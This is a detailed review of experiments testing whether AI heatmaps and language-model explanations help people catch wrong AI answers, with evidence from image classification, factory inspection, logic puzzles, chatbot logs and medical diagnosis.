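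Müller admits that the two kinds of task are hard to tell apart. In two of the experiments, people said whether a word matched an image. Müller classified one as a task about the image and the other, in which the word was an AI's prediction, as a task about the AI.

The method that produced the heatmap mattered less than one might expect, and even badly distorted heatmaps rarely did harm. In one experiment, people guessed ages from photographs of faces equally well with normal and distorted heatmaps. Müller suspects they already knew where to look, and the hard part was estimating an age from the wrinkles.

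### Judging whether the AI's label is right

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people can tell from a heatmap that a prediction is wrong. The study recruited 950 people online, 50 for each combination of method and task. In one task, participants saw a photograph of a bird and a Grad-CAM heatmap for the model's prediction, without the species name, and said whether they thought the prediction was correct. They rated 72.4% of the correct predictions as correct, and 67.2% of the incorrect ones. With photographs of everyday objects, the figures were 70.8% and 55.2%.

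In a harder task, participants saw four heatmaps for the same photograph, each for a different possible label, and picked the one for the correct label. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. With the birds, participants were right 71.2% of the time when the model's first choice was correct, but only 26.4% of the time when it was not. When asked instead which label the model had chosen, they identified 53.6% of its wrong choices, so the heatmaps helped participants tell which label the model favoured but not whether that label was correct.

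Kim and colleagues hid the names so that participants could not rely on what they already knew. They had no prediction-only group, because people with neither names nor heatmaps would have had no basis for judging the predictions. The experiment therefore shows that the heatmaps revealed little about errors, but it does not show the effect of adding a heatmap to a named prediction.

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) made that comparison in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*. They showed 320 laypeople photographs, each with the AI's label and confidence score, and asked whether the label was right. Some participants saw only this, while others also saw a heatmap or the three most similar photographs with the same label from the AI's training data. One type of heatmap came from a program, unconnected to the AI, that marks the most conspicuous object in a picture. The AI was right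 on only a third of the photographs, and the researchers had altered another third to fool it.

| What people saw besides the label | Everyday objects | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 72.4% correct | 61.7% correct |
| Score and Grad-CAM heatmap | 72.6% correct | 60.6% correct |
| Score and heatmap from a method that searches for the most important pixels | 73.9% correct | 56.7% correct |
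| Score and heatmap unrelated to the classifier | 72.1% correct | 61.7% correct |
| Score and three similar photographs | 76.1% correct | 57.2% correct |

With everyday objects, people's performance did not differ significantly between heatmaps, even though one of the heatmaps had nothing to do with the AI. With dogs, people did significantly worse with the pixel-search heatmap or the similar photographs than with the confidence score alone. Most laypeople can't tell a Gordon setter from a similar mountain dog, and a heatmap that covers much of the dog's body doesn't show them how.

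Nguyen and colleagues also estimated how well people would judge the AI's labels for unaltered photographs in their natural proportions, where the AI is usually right. For everyday objects, people who saw only a confidence score judged 84.8% of the labels correctly, and heatmaps added roughly two to four percentage points. Müller cites this experiment as one in which heatmaps did not help, which fits the table but overlooks this gain. But the heatmap unrelated to the classifier also produced a gain, so the benefit may not have come from learning about the AI. People who saw that heatmap rejected more labels than other participants did, which helped them when the AI was wrong.

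People still like having heatmaps. Participants in the HIVE experiments said they would prefer an AI without explanations only if it were at least 6.2 percentage points more accurate for a low-risk task, or 10.9 points for a high-risk one. Some recent evaluations still rely on such impressions. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether a heatmap made them trust the model's classification. In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 people said which object in a photograph a heatmap pointed to, and in *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 people named an object from a heatmap and a partly masked photograph. These tasks measure whether a heatmap is convincing or easy to read, not whether it helps people reject a wrong label.

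### Predicting what the AI will answer

Heatmaps did better in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021), which asked people to learn how a model behaves. Participants studied five photographs with the model's answers and, in most groups, heatmaps. They then predicted the model's answers for seven new photographs without heatmaps, which could have given away the answers. They went through this cycle three times.

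The researchers used three pairs of classes, with about 240 people for each pair. The first model was supposed to tell huskies from wolves but relied on the background, such as snow or grass. By the last round, people who had seen no heatmaps correctly predicted 62.9% of its answers, compared with 84.1% for people who had seen Grad-CAM heatmaps. Another group saw heatmaps that marked eye-catching parts of the picture without reference to the model, and predicted 61.4%. The benefit therefore came from information about the model, not just from having something extra to look at.

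The second model distinguished two families of leaves that laypeople can't tell apart by shape. People's accuracy at predicting its answers rose from 78.6% without heatmaps to 86.3% with SmoothGrad, a method that averages the gradients over many noisy copies of a picture. Plain gradients were among the most useful methods for the leaves, though they had been among the least useful for the huskies. The third model often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and no heatmap helped significantly. In the last round, people correctly predicted 58.8% of its answers without heatmaps and 54.1% with Grad-CAM.

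Colin and colleagues checked whether the heatmaps for the foxes were less faithful to the model, and found no sign that they were. Across the other two tasks, some of the methods that scored best on a standard test of faithfulness were the least useful to people. They propose instead that a heatmap shows people where to look but not what to look for.

### Where the model looked, and what it found there

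An invented example shows why this matters for foxes and not for huskies. Suppose the fox model goes by the apparent size of the ears, which are unusually large in kit foxes. A user sees three photographs with heatmaps:

| Photograph | AI's label | Red area | What the user can work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky on snow | Wolf | Snow | The model takes snow as a sign of a wolf |
| Kit fox facing the camera | Kit fox | Ears | The ears matter |
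| Kit fox with its ears turned sideways | Red fox | Ears | The ears matter |

After the first photograph, the user can predict that the model will call the next husky on snow a wolf, because the area the heatmap highlights, the snow, is practically the reason for the label. The two foxes have nearly identical heatmaps but different labels. In the third photograph, the fox has turned its ears, so they look small and the model mistakes them for a red fox's. The heatmap is faithful, since the ears did decide the label, but it doesn't show that their apparent size was the reason, which the user would need to know.

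If the user has to name the fox, the third heatmap may even be persuasive. Ears are a sensible feature to use, so the red area seems to confirm that the model is competent. Red on a fence post would have warned the user, but the location of the red area doesn't reveal this error.

Colin and colleagues tested the idea by measuring how alike the highlighted parts of the two classes looked in each task. The more alike they looked, the less the heatmaps helped. The study used only three pairs of classes, so something else about the foxes could be responsible, but studies that added the missing information support the same explanation. Müller found several experiments that combined heatmaps with information about what the model had recognised in the red area, such as similar image parts or a score for a named concept. The combination worked better than the heatmap alone in all of them. But Müller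 warns that researchers often design such comparisons to make a new method look good.

A heatmap can also be useful when people don't yet know where to look. In two of the reviewed studies, researchers used heatmaps as feedback while teaching people to distinguish similar species, and the learners later classified new images more accurately. Once someone has pointed out the vein pattern on a leaf, a learner can see for themselves how it differs between two families.

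### Looking for a flaw that nobody has mentioned

The husky example suggests that heatmaps suit people who check a model before others use it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, made the check more realistic by not telling some participants what to look for. They trained models to rely on an irrelevant cue, such as a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To confirm that a model had picked up the cue, they added it to images that the model had not put in the class associated with that cue. They counted a model as faulty if adding the cue switched more than 85% of its answers to that class, and as sound if no cue switched more than 10%.

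They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned some participants about possible irrelevant cues and left the others to find out for themselves. The table gives the median ratings.

| What people saw | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
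|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Among people who received no warning, heatmaps lowered the median rating of the faulty model from 4 to 3. Müller counts this as a benefit. Adebayo and colleagues count it as a failure, because 3 is the middle of the scale and not a rejection. The ratings from people who were warned favour Adebayo's reading. Those who saw heatmaps also gave the sound model a 4 and the faulty one a 3, which was not significantly lower than the 4 it got from warned people who saw only predictions. Only the warned group with concept scores rejected the faulty model, and they could do so because someone had already thought to include the irrelevant cue among the concepts.

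Part of the difficulty comes from the heatmaps themselves. Adebayo and colleagues compared them with an ideal heatmap that marks only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. For dog photographs with a tag, the similarity across four methods was between 0.71 and 0.88 when the model relied on the tag, and between 0.73 and 0.81 when it ignored the tag. Heatmaps tend to highlight a conspicuous tag in both cases, so a user who distrusts every model whose heatmap highlights the tag will also reject sound ones. The blurred background caused the opposite problem, because none of the methods reliably revealed that the model depended on it. A heatmap also can't reveal that a model relies on a cue, such as the tag, when the image doesn't contain it.

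*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown cues after all, and offers a way to score how well they do so. A good score would mean that the explanation contains the information, but a person would still have to notice the cue and realise that it is irrelevant, which may take expert knowledge if the image is an X-ray.

### Heatmaps in a factory and on chest X-rays

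The strongest evidence in favour of heatmaps appeared after Müller's February 2024 search. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) ran their first experiment in a Siemens factory in Switzerland with workers whose job includes inspecting products. Each worker had at most 35 minutes to judge 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of them defective. An AI scored every board from 0 to 100, with a score under 90 indicating a suspected defect. The comparison group saw only this score, while the other group also saw a heatmap of the places where the board seemed to differ from a faultless one.

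The main measure was balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of faultless boards approved + share of defective boards rejected)

An inspector who approves everything gets 50% on this measure, although 86% of the boards are faultless. Workers with heatmaps reached 96.3%, against 88.6% for those with only the score, a gain of 7.7 points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0). They caught 93.0% of the defects, against 82.0%, and took no longer. They also followed more of the AI's right answers (98.6% against 93.5%) and overruled more of its wrong ones (96.9% against 86.4%). Senoner and colleagues left 8 of the 56 workers out of the analysis, mostly for running out of time, but the result held with them included.

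In the second experiment, 113 US radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%. The gain came from healthy X-rays, of which they correctly cleared about 77% instead of 68%, while they found 90.4% of the lesions with or without heatmaps. With heatmaps, they followed more of the AI's right answers (82.1% against 72.4%) but overruled fewer of its wrong ones (50.8% against 57.7%). Senoner and colleagues conclude that heatmaps made experts more likely to overrule errors, but this was true only of the factory workers. Neither result about errors is very reliable, because the AI's published accuracy implies that it was wrong on only five images in each experiment.

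The nature of the task is a better explanation than job experience for why heatmaps helped so much more here than with dogs and birds. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with laypeople recruited online, heatmaps still raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points. A defect on a circuit board may be one small missing part among many, and an inspector has about ten seconds per board, so the main difficulty is finding where to look. In the dog experiment, everyone could already see the dog. Once factory workers look at the right spot, they can see whether a part is missing, which also lets them dismiss false alarms.

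The heatmap also showed workers where the suspected defect was, while workers who saw only a score, such as 70, knew just that the board might be faulty. A plain circle around the suspected defect might have worked just as well. The gain is still as valuable to a factory, but it is stronger evidence for showing people where a suspected fault is than for explaining how a model reasons. Müller left similar detection studies out of the review because they mixed the effect of the heatmap with that of the AI's help in general.

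Older research on visual inspection, in which people search images for targets with the help of automatic markings, fits this account. Müller reports that correct markings consistently improved performance, while wrong ones made people miss real targets and report false ones. In a recent quality-control experiment with simulated heatmaps, people did worse with misplaced markings than with no explanation. Distorted heatmaps did no harm when people guessed ages, because they didn't need the location information for that task. A good heatmap can help more, and a bad one can do more damage, when the task depends more on location.

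## Do written explanations from language models help people catch wrong answers?

A heatmap can show that a model relied on a fox's ears to label it, but a sentence can add that the ears looked too small for a kit fox, which a user can check against the photograph and dispute. Written explanations might therefore help people catch errors that heatmaps leave hidden. They might also hide errors, since a language model can write a fluent argument for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) points out that earlier work on over-reliance diagnosed the problem without offering a formal measure of whether a model's justifications help users tell right answers from wrong ones. Several recent experiments do report results for right and wrong answers separately, so readers can see what happened when the AI was wrong.

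### Puzzles in pictures and puzzles in words

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with science and engineering students, who earned money for each correct answer. Two used picture puzzles like those in intelligence tests. Each puzzle shows a grid of shapes that follows a rule, with one panel missing, and the student has to pick the missing panel from eight options.

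In the first experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either an occlusion heatmap from DCNet, a network trained on such puzzles, or a few lines of reasoning from the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The AI's answer raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Accuracy was 48.8% after the explanation, and the students' confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale, a small but statistically significant change. When the AI was wrong, students were right 33.7% of the time both before and after the explanation.

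The students' confidence in their first answer mattered much more. When students disagreed with the AI, the least confident adopted its answer 81.8% of the time, compared with 35.9% for the most confident. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from explanations. By the third stage, the students had also already decided twice about the same puzzle, so they may have been reluctant to change their minds again.

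The second experiment avoided that problem by giving separate groups different kinds of help. Each of 100 students solved ten puzzles, and students with AI help got the right answer from it on six and a wrong answer on four. Students without AI scored 24.6%. The four groups with AI scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, differences small enough to be due to chance. These groups varied more in how often they corrected the AI's errors. Students who read Claude's explanations corrected 13 of 80 errors (16.2%), while students who saw a probability for each of the eight options corrected 30 of 80 (37.5%). The variation in correction rates across all four AI groups narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.055).

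Even a significant difference would have been hard to interpret, because the two groups used different models and different puzzles. Claude supplied the written explanations and DCNet supplied the probabilities. Cohen and colleagues chose each group's puzzles so that its model got six right and four wrong. Claude's four errors may therefore have been harder to correct than DCNet's. DCNet also often spread its probabilities over several options, which gave students a visible reason for doubt.

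The researchers calculated how well a simple rule would have done. The rule accepts DCNet's answer when its top option leads the next by more than ten percentage points, and otherwise keeps the student's answer. It would have scored 69.5%, compared with 60.5% for the students themselves. It would have corrected slightly fewer errors than they did (31.2%) but kept 95.0% of DCNet's correct answers, while the students accepted only 75.8%, so its whole advantage came from rejecting correct answers less often.

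The third experiment used logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and produced a very different result. Eighty students each answered ten questions with help from ChatGPT-5, which again got six of them right.

| What students saw | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers corrected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and the AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
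| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and a probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Students who read the AI's explanations accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. They were also the only group to do better than the AI, which scored 60%. This is the strongest evidence so far that a written explanation can help people catch errors, although these students still corrected fewer than half of the AI's wrong answers.

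The advantage in accuracy over each of the other groups was statistically significant. The evidence on error recovery is less clear, because Cohen and colleagues report exactly the same test statistic for it as for accuracy. Two different measures are very unlikely to produce identical statistics, so one of the figures is probably a copying mistake. Students given the AI's explanations corrected 38 of 80 errors, while students given only its answer corrected 22 of 80. The difference is large, but each group had only 20 students.

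Explanations helped with logic questions but not with picture puzzles, and Cohen and colleagues suggest that this is because the format has to fit the task. A reader has to turn a sentence about a picture puzzle back into shapes, whereas an LSAT question and its explanation are both in words. The prompts also differed. For the picture puzzles, the researchers asked Claude to explain the option it chose. For the LSAT, they asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two on every option, describing what the option said and how it related to the argument, so someone who doubted the AI's choice could also read about the right answer. The descriptions may also have made some dense English easier to follow for students whose English proficiency had not been tested.

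The probabilities may also explain part of the contrast. ChatGPT-5 generated its own confidence estimates in words and numbers, and these were often very high for wrong answers, so users had little warning of errors. The experiments differ in task, model, explanation and probabilities, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these causes.

### Arguments on one side or both

Palod and colleagues tested more directly whether reading the case against an answer helps people judge it more accurately. Their 125 participants had finished secondary school, and the questions came from the very hard entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. The researchers wanted people who could follow an argument about physics or chemistry but could rarely solve the problem themselves. Each participant judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents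 for every correct judgment.

One group saw only R1's answers, another read its full reasoning trace, and a third read a summary of the trace by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The other two groups read arguments by DeepSeek V3. One saw only arguments for the answer, and the other saw arguments for and against it. Participants had to say whether the answer was right, without supplying a better one, so "caught" in the table means only that they rejected the answer.

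| What people saw besides the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 45.8% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 46.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 49.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 42.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 53.1% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong (the last column). By that measure, false trust was highest among people who saw no explanation, which the researchers attribute to participants' limited knowledge. This contradicts their statement that traces and one-sided arguments significantly increased false trust compared with no explanation. If false trust instead means the share of wrong answers that people accepted, only the one-sided argument did worse than no explanation,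 and only by about four percentage points.

They also describe the trace as persuasive but not informative, which seems too harsh. People who read it accepted nearly 15 percentage points more of the right answers than people who saw no explanation, and caught just as many of the wrong ones. The gap between how often people accepted right and wrong answers was 6 points without an explanation, and 21 points with either the trace or arguments on both sides. Overall accuracy was also the same for the two formats, at 60.4%, but two-sided arguments would be better where accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

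The evidence for that preference is weak. People shown two-sided arguments caught 7.3 points more errors than people shown only the answer, while those shown a one-sided argument caught 3.8 points fewer. But with 25 people per group each seeing four wrong answers, each group made only 100 decisions, and two groups of that size can easily differ by seven points by chance.

Participants said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, although a different model had written it afterwards. They said the same of R1's own trace in 56.5% of cases. Participants accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they found it unhelpful, but they judged more answers correctly when they found it unhelpful (66.7%, compared with 55.8%). A confusing trace may therefore have served as a warning, even if neither kind of trace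 faithfully described what had produced the answer.

Whether explanations helped also seemed to depend on what the reader already knew. Participants who said they couldn't solve a problem judged 46.7% of answers correctly without an explanation, and between 51% and 59% with any kind of explanation. Those who said they knew the solution did best without an explanation, at 80.0%, and worst with arguments on both sides, at 61.5%. The second comparison involves few cases, because the researchers had chosen problems that few participants would know how to solve, but an argument against the right answer could plausibly unsettle someone who already had it.

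### Explanations, links and contradictions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* tested 308 US adults on yes-or-no questions such as "Do more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil?" The researchers chose 12 questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly. For each question, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote one explanation supporting the right answer and one supporting the wrong answer. Each participant saw some answers with an explanation, some with three links from the AI search engine Perplexity, some with both and some with neither.

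| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people follow more of both the right and the wrong answers, while links made them follow more right answers and fewer wrong ones. The figures for wrong answers are low partly because of the questions chosen, for which the wrong answer usually matched what people already believed. The differences between the rows are therefore more informative than the figures themselves.

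The explanations seem to have satisfied many readers without helping them judge the answers. When there were no links, participants rated how well the explanations justified the answers at an average of 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. Explanations also reduced the share of participants who said they would be likely to ask a follow-up question after a wrong answer, from 65.3% to 27.6%.

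Links helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. Another 45 opened at least one every time they had the chance. Some participants took the mere presence of links as a sign of credibility, which would be a mistake if the sources were bad. In this experiment, all the sources were real and relevant, and they tended to be accurate, so a user who clicked had a good chance of finding the right answer.

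Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil began with "yes" but then gave the country's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. That is roughly half, which a reader can work out without knowing anything about South America. People rejected 30.3% of the answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 16.7% of those with consistent ones, so they still accepted about 70% of the answers that were refuted by the explanations they were shown. The researchers didn't create the contradictions deliberately, so the three questions may have been easier in other ways.

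### Longer text and stronger wording

If readers can't judge the content of an explanation, they may go by its length or tone. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a model's answer was right after reading its explanation. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 (an older Google model) and GPT-4o, which the researchers accessed in its mini version. To score how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, they used

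AUC = pairs in which the right answer got more confidence ÷ all pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The researchers first calculated this score for the models' own confidence, which they read from the probabilities the models assigned to possible answers, and got between 0.75 and 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60. The probabilities therefore contained a good deal of information about which answers were doubtful, but the explanations conveyed very little of it to readers.

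In a second round, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones had 24 to 34. The shortest version was a single sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." People became more confident as the explanations got longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with long explanations (0.54) than with the single sentence (0.57).

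People were also much less confident after "I am not sure" than after "I am sure". To estimate what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence, the researchers kept only the responses where the two already matched. With these responses, people's confidence followed the model's accuracy more closely, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own final answers were no more accurate, however, because people who doubted the model's answer rarely had a better one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, when people chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

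Marusich and colleagues tested whether their neutral, persuasive and extremely persuasive explanations affected people's decisions. Their 320 participants predicted the students' results or people's incomes, and saw GPT-4o's prediction either alone or with one of the three kinds of explanation. After each decision, participants learned whether they had been right. Accuracy didn't change detectably as the explanations became more persuasive (p = 0.44), though the researchers had expected it to fall.

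People followed the AI more often when it gave an explanation, and the neutral explanation had the clearest effect. Agreement was significantly higher with it than with the prediction alone, but seemed to taper off when the wording became extreme. People who read the extremely persuasive version also took much longer to decide, even though timing started only after the whole text had appeared.

When people agree more often with an AI that is right about 70% of the time, their accuracy stays the same only if their acceptance rate rises more than twice as much for wrong answers as for right ones. Marusich and colleagues found that acceptance of wrong predictions rose as much as acceptance of right ones, and in some cases more. They had not planned this analysis, and the experiment may have been too small to detect a gain in accuracy of a point or two. But participants showed some ability to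 tell good advice from bad when they saw only the prediction, and the explanations seem to have weakened that ability. About 30% of participants given the bare prediction or the neutral explanation outperformed the AI, compared with 23% in the two groups given persuasive explanations, though this difference could be due to chance.

### Finding the faulty step

If an explanation is written in steps, a careful reader could find the faulty step rather than just agree or disagree with the whole. Lim and colleagues tested this with 50 people recruited in university classes. They took correct solutions written by GPT-5 in six formats, planted one error in some of them, such as a wrong calculation or a false premise, and asked participants to point to the faulty step. The table also shows which format people preferred overall.

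| Format | Preferred by | Found the planted error | Reported an error in a correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with no steps | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% |
| Plain chain of steps | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| One chain out of several, with the share that agreed | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |
| Plan, then its execution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| General template, then the case | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |

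The plan format was the most popular but among the worst for finding errors. Its headings make a solution look well organised, but the reader has to check both the plan and its execution. The plain chain did best on both measures, and people found it easiest to understand and said they would rely on it most.

Lim and colleagues conclude that people's preferences are a poor guide to what helps them verify an answer. The results support a weaker version of this claim. The plan got 13 votes and the plain chain 11, so people hardly preferred one over the other. Each participant looked for errors in only one problem, shown in all six formats, so each percentage comes from a few dozen judgments at most. The difference in false reports between the plain chain and the series of smaller problems could be as small as 2 out of 26 against 5 out of 24. The difference between the plain chain and the plan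 in how often people found errors is much larger and harder to dismiss.

The task was also easier than real use in one respect, because participants could compare several solutions to the same problem, some with an error and some without. A chatbot user normally sees one solution, and nobody has asked them to look for a mistake. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that readers' trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with the model's answer, and that people who missed a flaw in its reasoning still reported high trust. Missing steps were hard to notice, perhaps because readers fill such gaps themselves without realising it.

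### How users question answers in real conversations

In experiments, researchers tell participants that the AI may be wrong and ask them to judge every answer, whereas users outside the laboratory decide for themselves whether to question anything. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied 489,283 chatbot responses, each with the user's next message. The data came from two collections of conversations that users had shared or agreed to donate. A language model sorted the messages by whether the user asked for evidence or confirmation, disputed the answer, or carried on.

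When users replied to a claim that could be checked, they questioned it in 28.7% of 368,644 cases. Continuing without questioning a claim doesn't prove that a user believed it, since some will have checked it elsewhere. The figures also exclude users who left without replying. The study has no record of which answers were right, so it can't show whether users questioned the incorrect answers.

Questioning was concentrated in certain conversations. In the 10% of longer conversations with the most questioning, users questioned at least 70% of answers. The features of a response predicted the user's next message only slightly better than guessing, with a score of 0.55 on a scale like the one Steyvers and colleagues used, where 0.5 is guessing. The conversation's topic, its purpose and how far it had progressed together predicted the next message slightly better, with a score of 0.59.

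Visible reasoning was not consistently associated with how people questioned answers. In one collection, it was more strongly associated with disputing an answer than with asking for evidence, and in the other the pattern was reversed. The collections had different chatbots and users, and people who see a reasoning trace may already be asking harder questions, so these results don't show that the traces caused the reactions.

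The conversations also suggest that users seldom get the kind of help that worked in the experiment with links. About 32% of responses appealed to research, reports or experts, but only 1.3% contained a written web address. After correcting for phrases that the software had wrongly counted as appeals to authority, Biswas and Lin estimate that such appeals were about 16 times as common as web addresses. Without a link, a phrase like "according to experts" gives users a reason for confidence but no way to check it. However, the collections may have lost some sources that users could originally see. In the records from Perplexity, about 40% of responses with citation-like wording had no surviving link or source.

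### Would stronger models change the results?

The experiments used models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, and developers have since released much stronger ones. Some of the findings are more about readers than models. People became more confident as text got longer with all three models that Steyvers and colleagues tested, and there is no obvious reason why long answers from a better model would have less effect. Marusich and colleagues reran their prompts on newer models and got similar enough predictions and texts that they don't expect repeating the experiment to change the results much. However, their task gave the model only a dozen facts about a student, which limits how accurate any model's predictions can be, so a stronger model would have little room to do better.

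Other findings depend on the errors a model makes. A stronger model would probably contradict itself less often, so users would lose a warning that helped some of them reject wrong answers. Lim and colleagues planted errors that a careful reader could locate in a single step, but a capable model may make errors that only an expert would notice. However, a stronger model may be better at setting out the case for every option, as ChatGPT-5 did for the LSAT questions. Most participants in these experiments were students or online workers without specialist knowledge, whereas a radiologist can compare a model's description with the scan.

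The largest change would come from accuracy itself. Researchers deliberately chose questions on which the AI was right only 50% or 60% of the time. If p is the share of right AI answers, a the share of those that users accept and r the share of wrong ones that they correct, users do better than the AI alone only when

p ÷ (1 − p) < r ÷ (1 − a).

The LSAT students who read explanations accepted 89.2% of the AI's right answers and corrected 47.5% of its wrong ones. At those rates, they would outperform any AI that is right less than about 81% of the time. Students who saw only the answer would outperform an AI only if it were right less than about 42% of the time. By this standard too, the explanations made the students much more useful as a check on the AI. But if the AI were right 95% of the time, students who read explanations would score only 87% at the same rates, because they would reject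 far more right answers than they would correct wrong ones.

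## Do explanations help doctors make better diagnoses?

Doctors can often check an AI's explanation against their own knowledge, which most participants in the experiments on written explanations could not do. Medicine has more trials with professional users than any other field, but their results conflict. In one, radiologists followed wrong advice half as often when they saw heatmaps. In others, explanations made no detectable difference or led doctors to accept more errors.

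### How often doctors follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice even when other evidence contradicts it. Doctors show it even when the screen gives no explanation. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The researchers made up a suggested grade for each mammogram, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion* gives the results by the radiologists' level of experience.

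| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists correctly graded fewer than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The review warns against applying these figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated.

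A July 2026 study found a similar effect when an AI overlooked a cancer. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the median share of cancers that radiologists found fell from 71% to 39%. Eye tracking showed that they looked at the cancers less often and for less time. Explanations may be of little use against this kind of error, because a heatmap or a box marks only what the AI has found.

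### The same explanations for doctors and lay people

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026), Xu, Hu and colleagues gave doctors and lay people the same four kinds of AI help with photographs of skin. Some participants saw only the AI's label and its confidence. Others also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap, three similar photographs with the same label, or a written explanation. The language model GPT-4V wrote the explanations after receiving the photograph and a label from a separate classifier. Its prompt told it to give reasons for that label, list only criteria it was certain of, and say nothing else, so the explanations expressed no doubt even when the label was wrong.

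Each of the 623 lay participants looked at 12 photographs of moles and decided whether each mole was a melanoma or harmless. The AI classified ten of them correctly. Its help raised the participants' average accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table shows the change in percentage points for each kind of help.

| What lay people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
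| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations produced the largest gain when the AI was right and the largest loss when it was wrong. They helped overall because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. At the rates in the table, a written explanation is better than the bare label only if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. Even with the AI's help, lay people did worse than the AI alone, which was right 83.3% of the time, so anything that made them agree with it more often was likely to raise their score.

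The differences between the rows are less certain than they look, because neither the extra gain nor the extra loss from written explanations, compared with the bare label, was statistically significant on its own. The gap between the two was significant (p = 0.032). This supports the conclusion that the text made people defer more, but it is little evidence of how the text affected overall accuracy.

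Lay people also seemed unable to tell good text from bad. Three dermatologists rated the explanations. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, lay people still gained about nine points more from text than from similar photographs, and about 11 more than from heatmaps. In one case, the classifier labelled an unusual but harmless mole as a melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". The description was plausible, but a dermatologist would know that harmless moles can be lopsided too, while most lay people wouldn't.

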